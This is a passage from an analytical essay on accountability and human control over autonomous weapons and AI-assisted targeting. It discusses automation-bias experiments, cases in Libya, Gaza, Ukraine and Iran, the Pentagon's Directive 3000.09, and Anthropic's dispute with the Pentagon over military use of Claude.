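On Article 36's criteria, her control depends first on what she knows about the traffic. Suppose a civilian lorry enters the square once every two hours on average, at random times. The chance that at least one arrives during the 30-minute mission is 1 − e<sup>−0.25</sup>, or about 22 per cent. If we ignore the possibility that the munition finds a launcher first, the chance that it attacks a civilian lorry is about 1.2 per cent. If it circled for four hours, the chance of a lorry arriving would rise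 to about 86 per cent and the risk of a mistaken attack to about 9.5 per cent. Sending it for 30 minutes over a square with sides twice as long and the same density of traffic would raise the risk from 1.2 to about 4.9 per cent.

A commander who has these figures, has watched the road that morning and can call off the munition meets the conditions fairly well. If she has no figures for the traffic, she learns much less from a 30-minute limit, because the road may lead to a market that opens ten minutes after launch. Limits on time and area give her control only because they make it possible to find out what will be in that area during that time.

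The munition itself does worse on the tracking test. If a launcher's crew climbed down and surrendered, or a school party stopped beside it, the commander would have a strong reason not to attack, but the munition would still dive because the launcher's shape and heat would be the same. It does not track those reasons. The wider system might, if an operator is watching the video and has enough time to abort. If the enemy jams the link, the only safeguard left is the commander's choice of place. Choosing an empty area where school parties are very unlikely to appear makes the munition's inability to respond to them matter less. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that the required reliability will need a reasonable threshold. If the area is remote enough, a crude weapon could come close to meeting that threshold for civilians, but not for the surrendering crew.

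Tracing requires someone who understands both the weapon and the situation. The manufacturer's engineer knows about the one lorry in 20 but not about this farmland, while the commander knows the road but may have been told only that the munition is "approved". Each has only part of the knowledge needed to judge the risk, so neither can fairly answer for all of it. Article 36 similarly says that knowledge of the aim, the technology and the surroundings must be brought together so that a person can make an informed judgement.

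The failure may still trace back to somebody else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. If the commander could have asked for the error rate and did not, she neglected that duty. If the procurement office kept the figure from her, the office is at fault. Kozlovski notes that the theory deliberately leaves open how much a person has to understand. For this munition, the commander needs to know what besides a launcher sets it off, and how often, but she surely doesn't need to know how its neural network stores a picture of one.

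### Whether people check what the machine tells them

These tests assume that a person who has information and time will use them. Automation bias is the main reason to doubt this, and until recently there was little evidence about it from military tasks.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten timed ones, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they answered, received advice that was randomly right or wrong, and could then change their answer. They were told the advice came from either a human analyst or an algorithm.

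They changed it in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. However, the differences are modest. The rate also includes sensible changes from wrong to right, so it measures how much people rely on advice more than how often they rely on it wrongly.

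In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who are closer to the people who would use such systems. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. A statistical model of only the rounds with wrong advice predicted rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

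The cadets also paid attention to how well tested their adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told it had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still being tested. The matched members of the public changed theirs almost equally often in both cases. This is encouraging for anyone who wants commanders to read test reports, but the cadets differed from the public in more than training. They had also done much better in the practice rounds (77 per cent correct against 52), although the statistical model controlled for this.

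Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that unwarranted distrust of algorithms was much more common than automation bias. The published counts cast doubt on that conclusion. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and algorithms gave advice in about 44 per cent of rounds, which implies roughly 520 easier rounds with advice. The comparison uses 516. It therefore seems to include nearly every easier round with an algorithm, even those in which the algorithm agreed with a cadet who was already right and who rejected no advice by keeping that answer.

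*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports far more deference. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight aerial pictures in succession, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them it was fallible.

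When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment, with 135 people, and in 67.3 per cent in the second, with 423. Their accuracy in those cases fell from an initial 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment, and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second. The robot's appearance made little difference. Even when a plain machine gave its opinion in a text box, people reversed their answers 65.1 per cent of the time. People who thought the robot intelligent changed their answers more often, and those who were confident in their first answer did so less often.

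Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedure. Their figures also count only disagreements, whereas the West Point counts seem to include agreements, so the two are not directly comparable. But I think much of the remaining difference comes from what participants could check. In the easier aircraft rounds, the evidence was on the screen and a guide explained how to read it. In the drone task, the evidence was no longer visible, and participants had only an uncertain memory and the machine's answer to go on. An officer who sees a target's score but not the footage behind it is in a position closer to the drone task.

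Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. Officers who follow wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time, as the model predicted for the cadets, will approve 4 of the 50, while officers who follow it about 60 per cent of the time will approve 30. Neither rate would carry over exactly to a headquarters, but an army that does not measure its own rate cannot know how effective its human check is. Participants in both experiments also had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an officer who sees the recommendation first has no earlier judgement of her own to defend.

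More reliable software will not necessarily help. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Somebody who has checked 300 correct recommendations has little reason to look hard at the next one. Improving the weapon can therefore weaken the human control that is supposed to catch its remaining mistakes.

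Some judgements have no answer that people can look up in a guide. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 62 American military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser. Then, in an imaginary war, they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. Their adviser recommended the choice with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers. Thirty cadets changed their answer, and the proportion was almost the same for the robot (20 of 41) as for the human (10 of 21). When the adviser then recommended protecting the civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed again.

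There was no group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds because they thought again, and a change of mind doesn't show that anyone made a mistake. Still, the usual case for keeping a person in charge is that she brings moral judgement to the decision, and here that judgement shifted easily with the latest recommendation. The robot was no worse than a human adviser in this respect. But unlike a robot, a staff officer who talks a commander into a bad decision can be questioned and disciplined.

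### The operator as a crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the nearest operator can take the moral and legal blame when an automated system fails, though she had little control over what it did. The title compares her to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operator protects the reputation of the machine and of those who built it. Elish also calls such operators "liability sponges".

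Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level the operators needed, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

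Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to what the headline left out. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running. Workers had been told to test valves in a way that saved money. The designers had built a control room that misled its users about what was happening. Elish finds the same pattern in the treatment of the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people, and she sees a risk of it with self-driving cars.

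The military record fits her idea less well. The British board cleared the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and the only letter of censure over the Iranian airliner was withdrawn. In those cases the institution protected its operators along with its machines, and nobody took the blame, perhaps because no rule had named an operator in advance as responsible for the system. A requirement that every autonomous weapon have a responsible operator would create such a person. If a strike then caused a scandal, a ministry that wanted to keep the weapon would have an obvious reason to blame that operator.

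At least in theory, the tracing condition rules out naming a responsible person arbitrarily. Kozlovski says that designating the safety driver or a software engineer in this way would not satisfy the condition in the case of the self-driving Uber that killed Elaine Herzberg. The responsible person must have the training and the mental and physical capacity for the role, and the technology must let them use both. A government that adopts the phrase "meaningful human control" without these requirements can satisfy it by naming someone and giving them a button to press.

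### When a controller can fairly be blamed

Whether a person approves each strike can be a misleading measure of human control, as two examples show. In the first, an officer launches the munition over the farmland. She has read the test report, knows the traffic, watches the video and can abort, but she does not approve individual strikes. In the second, an officer uses decision-support software that proposes buildings to bomb. He approves every strike himself, 60 an hour, with a score and a small picture for each, and his colonel questions him whenever the rate falls.

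By the usual definitions, only the first officer is using an autonomous weapon. A rule that a human must approve each target would forbid her mission and permit the second officer's. Yet she has much more control than he does over whom the weapon kills. If her munition hits a farmer's lorry, an investigator can ask whether a 1.2 per cent risk was acceptable for that target, and she can give a real answer. If the second officer approves the wrong house, he can say little except that the score was high and he had a minute to decide.

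The second officer is still at fault if the picture clearly showed children and he approved the strike anyway, however fast he had to work. He may also have had a duty to report that nobody could check targets properly at that speed. But most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the pace and decided what he would see, and an inquiry that stopped at the second officer would not reach them. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the error comes from the senior levels that wrote the procedures.

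An army could test whether its officers check the software's recommendations or simply approve them before anyone died. During exercises, it could insert known false targets into the recommendations and count how many the officers caught. It could also ask officers to explain why a target was lawful without mentioning the software's score. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a recommendation, or showing it only when they ask for it. Recording refusals would also help, as long as refusing didn't hurt anyone's chances of promotion.

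All of this takes time, and armies buy these systems largely to save time. If checking a building properly takes ten minutes, the second officer can approve 6 an hour instead of 60, and his colonel must either accept the slower pace or find nine more officers. A state that accepts neither can keep him at his post and still describe the system as under human control, but it should not expect a court to be able to determine from his signature who was responsible for the deaths.

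## Autonomy and AI targeting in battle, 2020 to 2026

Some officers already approve targets almost as fast as software proposes them, and some drones can finish an attack without a radio link to their pilot. The most discussed examples come from Libya, Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. People left different parts of the work to machines in each, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Kargu-2 in Libya

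In March 2020, forces supporting Libya's UN-backed government were driving the troops of the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar away from Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), its final report on sanctions to the Security Council, contained what looked to reporters like the first official record of robots hunting people. The panel wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It gave as an example the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone that dives on its target and explodes. The panel added that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, in a passage reproduced in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

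That wording does not settle whether any drone attacked autonomously. The panel attributed the attacks to combat drones "or" autonomous weapons, so people may have piloted the aircraft that did most or all of the damage. The phrase "remotely engaged" also suggests a person at the controls. The remark about connectivity describes what the weapons could do, not what any particular drone did that month. KPBS (2021) reported that the Kargu-2 can fly either autonomously or under manual control. Its Turkish manufacturer, STM, denied that it could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The panel wrote that Haftar's forces had suffered significant casualties but, as an article in the ICRC casebook points out, never said outright that an autonomous drone had killed anyone.

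The panel's report supports little more than the claim, as Al-Monitor (2021) put it, that Kargu-2 drones were probably in the fighting. Even if one of them chose and killed a retreating soldier by itself, that would not make the killing wrongful, since retreating is not surrendering. It would be wrongful if the soldier had stopped his truck and put his hands up, and a drone might not recognise that as surrender.

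To find out, an investigator would have to know which mode the operator had selected and what the drone's camera saw in its last few seconds. The drone explodes when it attacks, and its fragments can identify the model but probably not the mode. Any recording at the control station belongs to the side that launched the drone. The panel was checking who had brought weapons into Libya, not preparing criminal cases, and nobody is known to have faced trial over these attacks.

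### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is decision-support software that does not itself fire weapons. According to +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'*, an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, it marked suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people, along with their homes. Fortune (2024), reporting on the system, noted that most warnings about AI in war had concentrated on weapons that fire by themselves.

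Abraham's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had used such systems during the war. His text, reprinted by Progressive Hub, also describes a book whose author wanted machines to remove the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. The officers said the army did this by giving sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists, without requiring anyone to check why the software had marked a person or to look at the underlying intelligence. One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, according to the summary in Longreads (2024). The officers put the error rate at about 10 per cent.

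The Israeli military disputed nearly all of this. In a statement to the Guardian, which reported the findings at the same time, it denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that an attack would be lawful.

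Both sides agree that a person approved each strike but disagree about whether that person checked anything. The officers are fairly credible because they had first-hand knowledge and spoke against their own army's interest. However, they were anonymous, and no outsider has compared their account with the army's records. Those records could settle much of the dispute, since software that presents targets for approval can easily log how long each target stayed on the screen.

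If the officers are right, the check could not have caught the most important mistakes. Confirming that a target is a man exposes the error when the software has marked a woman, but not when it has mistaken a male teacher or policeman for a fighter. At a 10 per cent error rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been marked wrongly, though the army did not attack everyone on the list.

A more careful check was feasible. Spending twenty seconds on each of 37,000 people takes about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each would take 100 officers 37 days, working ten hours a day. An army in the first weeks of a war might not want to wait that long, but whoever made that choice about how to use its staff could be asked to defend it. So could whoever decided that a list with one wrong name in ten was good enough. Simpson and Müller would call that decision setting a tolerance level, and it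 is hard to imagine anyone justifying this level to the people wrongly on the list.

One officer also told Abraham that the army only checked whom it had killed when the target was senior. For a junior target, intelligence staff learned that the building had been hit and moved on to the next target. An army that works this way will not discover most of its mistakes. The army is not publicly known to have investigated or punished anybody for approving a target that Lavender had marked.

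### Drones in Ukraine that finish the attack alone

Small attack drones depend on a radio link, and jamming often cuts it in the last few hundred metres, when the drone is low and close to the enemy's transmitters. Terminal guidance is meant to solve this. The pilot locks on to a vehicle in the video, and software keeps the vehicle in the centre of the picture and steers the drone towards it even if the link fails. Under the Pentagon's definitions, such a drone is semi-autonomous, like a homing missile.

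There is little public evidence of how autonomous these drones are, and most of it comes from their makers. Fedorov's remark that Ukraine strives for full autonomy describes an ambition. In March 2026, Air Force Times quoted Matviyuk, a developer at the Ukrainian company Aero Center, as saying that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because the enemy camouflages them all. The article also gives American figures from 2024 for Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, which identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. Newer versions may do better, and software that analyses intelligence images has a different job from software on a cheap drone. But the figures help to explain why Aero Center and the other Ukrainian companies in the article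 considered the risk of collateral damage too high.

These companies are cautious partly because the software is not yet good enough, and that reason will weaken as it improves. If a later version found 90 per cent of camouflaged vehicles, a commander whose pilots kept losing their links would be under great pressure to let the software search for targets on its own.

Terminal guidance raises a smaller problem about responsibility. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in about 18 seconds. If the link fails and the vehicle turns out to be an ambulance, the pilot cannot call off the attack, but she chose the vehicle and can fairly be held responsible for that choice. If the software instead loses the vehicle behind a tree and locks on to the next one, it hits a target she never chose. Whether anyone is to blame then depends on how often the tracker was known to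 do this and whether anyone had told her.

An investigator would struggle to tell whether the pilot picked the wrong vehicle or the tracker failed. The pilot's recording stops when the link does, so it lacks the seconds in which the software was flying, and the explosion destroys whatever the drone had stored. Terminal guidance is most useful when the pilot has lost video, which is also when this footage is missing. The pilot and the manufacturer could therefore blame each other, and neither could easily be proved wrong.

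### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a war against Iran. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). By the end of the first month the total was 13,000. American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform made by Palantir. At around 10:45 on the first morning of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States was firing in that war.

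Estimates of the death toll differ. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children, and Shalev reports that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media put the total at 182. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes how hard it is to check such figures from abroad during an internet blackout.

Leaks to journalists suggest that the school became a target because the military thought the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes there years earlier and written a note, but that officers preparing the strike missed it, partly because the computer systems involved did not share data. The platform on which officers prepared targets also displayed alerts telling them to recheck old intelligence.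 Three sources told CNN that the alerts went unheeded for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, attributes the decision to ignore them to senior commanders in a hurry to supply targets for the start of the war.

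The role of artificial intelligence is much less clear. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, a language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. (Its maker, Anthropic, was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use it.) The New York Times (2026) reported instead that Claude does not create targets directly, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Investigators examined whether any AI model or data-processing program was to blame, but the Pentagon has not published their conclusions. Central Command declined to comment when reporters asked about it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

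All of the reported mistakes could have happened without artificial intelligence. An old file, a lost note and an ignored warning could have led to the same strike in 1999. The software could plausibly have contributed by making it possible to prepare so many targets for one day that a doubtful site stayed on the list, but confirming this would require the target records. The reported alert was correct. As on the *Vincennes*, the computer's information was better, and the people in charge did not act on it.

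The old file may also have kept a legal safeguard from applying. According to Just Security, soldiers in doubt about a building that normally serves civilians, such as a school, must presume it is civilian. An officer has no such doubt if the building is listed in the file as a naval base. He might also expect few civilian deaths and so judge the attack proportionate. Because both judgements depend on the file, somebody had a duty to make sure it was still accurate.

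### Who investigated

The military opened an inquiry under Army Regulation 15-6, which Lawfare describes as fact-finding ordered by a commander that can recommend further action. By 11 March, investigators had provisionally concluded that the United States was responsible. Human Rights Watch said the next day that these findings showed a violation of the laws of war that could not be dismissed as a "blameless mistake". A general from outside Central Command led the independent investigation. Central Command kept the first version of the report, which members of Congress say the general submitted in April.

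After a strike, the military normally assesses the damage in three stages. According to Cohen, it finished the first two within a week, and they pointed to an American strike. In the third, analysts usually go through all the satellite images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said this almost always happens immediately after a notable strike, but nobody had ordered it by early July. They also said that Central Command had "locked down" what the people involved had told investigators, so that officers still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from it. An American official said that the independent investigation replaced the third stage and needed more time because the failures went back years.

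The Pentagon had a clear reason not to look too closely. A year earlier, a third-stage review had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The general who ran the agency that wrote the review later lost his job. Cohen's sources said the Pentagon did not want a repeat.

In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had known almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit, but had still given no final account after more than 120 days. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the midterm elections. The elections took place on 3 November, and O'Connor found that the report was still unpublished on 26 November. By comparison, the military published its Kunduz report within seven months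 of that strike. There is no public account of anyone facing discipline over Minab.

The most severe official finding came in September from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission thought the failure to update the intelligence went beyond negligence, because the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission reached a similar conclusion about an attack on a sports centre in Lamerd that killed or wounded 22 civilians. Shalev reports that the mission had written to Washington three times and received no answer.

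Under the older standard for war crimes, a prosecutor would need to show that conduct was "reckless", but the International Criminal Court requires more. In the passages that Ynet and Shalev quote, however, the mission attributes the crime to the United States, not to any officer. Crootof's term "war tort" fits such a finding better, and the mission asked for full compensation. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission also wanted independent investigations and those responsible held to account.

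### Whether speed was to blame

These cases seem to support the view that the hardest problems of accountability arise when people formally make the decisions but make them too fast. The known victims in Gaza and Minab died in strikes that people approved. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets, which makes meaningful human control harder to ensure.

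This is right about the officer with 20 seconds, but not about the decisions that put him in that position. Somebody approved the use of Lavender's lists, apparently with an estimate of the error rate available, and somebody decided to ignore warnings about old intelligence on Iran. More than 1,000 targets in a day is about one every 86 seconds, but the United States and Israel chose the day the war began, and the American official traced the failures back over years, so the military had plenty of time to look at recent pictures of a building in Minab.

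So the accountability problem in Gaza and Iran lacks the difficulty Sparrow had in mind, because no machine's choice came between these senior people and the deaths. The speed of targeting could excuse junior officers at most. If the reports are accurate, a prosecutor would know which decisions to examine first, and American law already has offences such as dereliction of duty.

The record does not show that accountability would be easier with autonomous weapons. No public evidence establishes that such a weapon in Libya or Ukraine wrongly killed someone it had selected by itself, so there is no confirmed case to compare with the deaths in Minab. Software that proposes targets has also been used far more, and its operators can talk to reporters. If a drone did kill a surrendering driver outside Tripoli in 2020, his family would probably have no way of knowing that it had selected him by itself.

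### Records that are lost and records that somebody keeps

Missing evidence blocked the inquiry in every case, but it was missing for different reasons. In Libya and Ukraine, the most important data may never have left the drone. Better recording on board would help little if the drone explodes and the enemy is jamming its transmissions. Before take-off, an army could still record the mode the operator selected, the target profile, the area, the software version, and the known error rate. These records would show what risk somebody accepted, though not what the camera saw. Himmelreich thinks that risk is mostly what a commander should answer for.

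In Gaza and Iran, software on military computers helped produce the targets, and many of the relevant records probably still exist, so a new kind of black box would not help there. But no one outside the chain of command can demand the records and publish them. Even the US Congress seems to lack that power in practice, since some two dozen Democratic senators were still asking for the Minab report in July.

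Despite the secrecy, missile fragments, video, satellite pictures and leaks were enough for outsiders to identify the weapon that hit the school and for the UN mission to find recklessness. This evidence is much less useful for judging individuals. To convict a commander, a court would need to know whether she saw the alert, what it contained and what she did next. That information is in the targeting platform and in the interviews that Central Command locked down. The evidence still secret is therefore the evidence of a particular person's guilt, which Sparrow argues people should be able to find. The philosophical question of whether it would be fair to punish her has not come up yet, because nobody outside the military can identify her.

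President Trump told Fox News in July that he didn't think "anybody is ever going to be able to say what happened there". He was wrong if the platform recorded each time somebody dismissed an alert.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a human or a machine decides matters less than whether anyone checks the decision afterwards. He found that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and artificial intelligence can repeat such assumptions faster. The Minab school attracted investigators because so many children died there in one morning. With 13,000 targets in a month, smaller mistakes could easily have gone unnoticed, and the Pentagon had less capacity to look for them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had drastically cut the office that Congress created to prevent such accidents, according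 to Michigan Public (2026).

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and begun using more artificial intelligence to verify targeting intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). That could well save lives, because software can compare a ten-year-old file with last week's satellite picture and detect a playground. But officers preparing the first day's targets already had software that flagged their intelligence as old. Another alert will help only if commanders expect to have to explain why they dismissed it.

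## US policy and a supplier's refusal, 2012 to 2026

The United States already has rules on who must approve an autonomous weapon and what tests it must pass. The Pentagon issued the first version of its Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) described it as the first policy on fully autonomous weapons by any country. The directive requires senior officials to approve certain kinds of autonomous weapon twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. Neither the 2012 version nor the 2023 revision bans any autonomous weapon.

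### What the directive requires

Under both versions, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have preferred this phrase to "meaningful human control". The standard requires judgement somewhere in the process, but nobody has to approve each target, and the glossary does not define "appropriate". An officer who sends a munition to search farmland for 30 minutes makes one judgement, at launch. The officials who review the weapon decide whether one is enough.

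The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before formal development begins. A second review takes place before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. In the first review, the officials check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, or else stop or ask for instructions, and that its design takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. The limit on area and the check on non-targets were added in 2023. In the second review, the officials check that tests and training have shown that these safeguards work, that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways, and that lawyers have completed their review.

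Testers must use realistic conditions, including an adaptive enemy, look for unanticipated behaviour, and test again after software changes. The Department of Defense wrote in 2012 that such measures would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, but since 2023 it has asked only for "sufficient confidence". The newer wording is more honest, because no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in battle, but somebody has to decide how much confidence is sufficient. The 2023 revision makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Simpson and Müller wanted officials to be able to justify such tolerance levels to the people at risk, but the directive does not require anyone to publish them.

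Several kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people;
- supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles in the same way, an exemption added in 2023;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some forms of jamming.

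The Phalanx gun fits the second exemption. A drone that searched for enemy soldiers would fit none of the exemptions, so it would need both approvals, but the directive would not forbid it. The Tomahawk that hit the school in Minab would not have needed senior review, because people had chosen its target. Separate targeting software such as Maven probably falls outside the directive, which does not apply to systems that are not weapons.

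The revised text omits a 2012 safeguard that required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned aircraft would not pick a new target if its radio link failed. Terminal guidance on drones in Ukraine poses almost exactly that risk. The 2023 exemption depends only on whether the weapon has any mode in which it is "intended" to function autonomously, and a manufacturer could truthfully say that it never intended its tracker to change targets.

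The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 clause did not allow the legal review to be waived. The revised clause omits that exception, although a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. The need is most likely to seem urgent during a war, when officers are also under the most pressure to field a weapon before anyone has tested it properly.

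Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision turned a vague review process into a clear procedure, with a flowchart and a working group, but imposed no major new limits on development. An official quoted by the Department of Defense called it "a clarification, not a major change". Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the process has ever stopped a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 congressional research report that found no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, an official said he could not comment on individual systems. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review the directive again.

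### Who answers for a wrongful killing

The directive comes closest to assigning accountability where it requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The department's ethical principles add that its personnel remain responsible for their use of AI. The directive does not name anyone who must answer for a wrongful killing, and neither passage includes a penalty, a provision for investigation or any remedy for victims. Human Rights Watch called the revision an inadequate response to concerns about accountability and other issues.

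This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because the directive governs how the Pentagon develops and uses weapons, and military law already provides the punishments. The directive can, however, create duties whose breach is easy to recognise. It requires commanders to use a weapon in keeping with its testing and approval. If a commander sent a munition that officials had approved for the open desert into a crowded port, a prosecutor could explain what she did wrong without a theory of machine agency.

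The approval process also creates records. After a wrongful strike, an investigator could ask the three officials which test results they had seen, and ask the service for proof that it had trained the operator. If a weapon was exempted from senior review, the 2023 revision calls for a document explaining why. These are many of the records a court would want, but the Pentagon holds them, and the directive does not require it to show them to a victim's family. The signatures would also show only who approved the weapon, and officials who approved a well-tested weapon in good faith would have done nothing wrong.

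### The dispute over Claude

The directive binds the department but not its suppliers. In late 2025 one supplier, Anthropic, refused to drop its own limits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model Claude since 2024. The company had always prohibited them from using it for "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The prohibition existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see what the military asked Claude to do.

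In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, by then calling itself the Department of War, asked to use Claude on a new platform and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Such a clause would have allowed more than the directive does. The directive is department policy, which officials can waive or rewrite, and the law of war does not ban autonomous weapons as such. A promise of lawful use would therefore not have kept Claude out of these weapons.

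Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

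Two days later, Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. He added that such weapons could not be trusted to show the judgement of trained soldiers without proper oversight, and that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist. He objected to mass surveillance mainly because AI could combine scattered, legally available records into a full picture of anyone's life.

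Amodei's reasons in this statement did not include accountability, in the sense of somebody being liable to punishment if a weapon running on Claude killed the wrong person. His appeal to oversight comes nearest, but he presented oversight as a way to make up for the machine's poor judgement. An objection about reliability no longer applies once the software is reliable enough, whereas Sparrow's objection about accountability still does. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon with research to make them more reliable, but the department did not accept.

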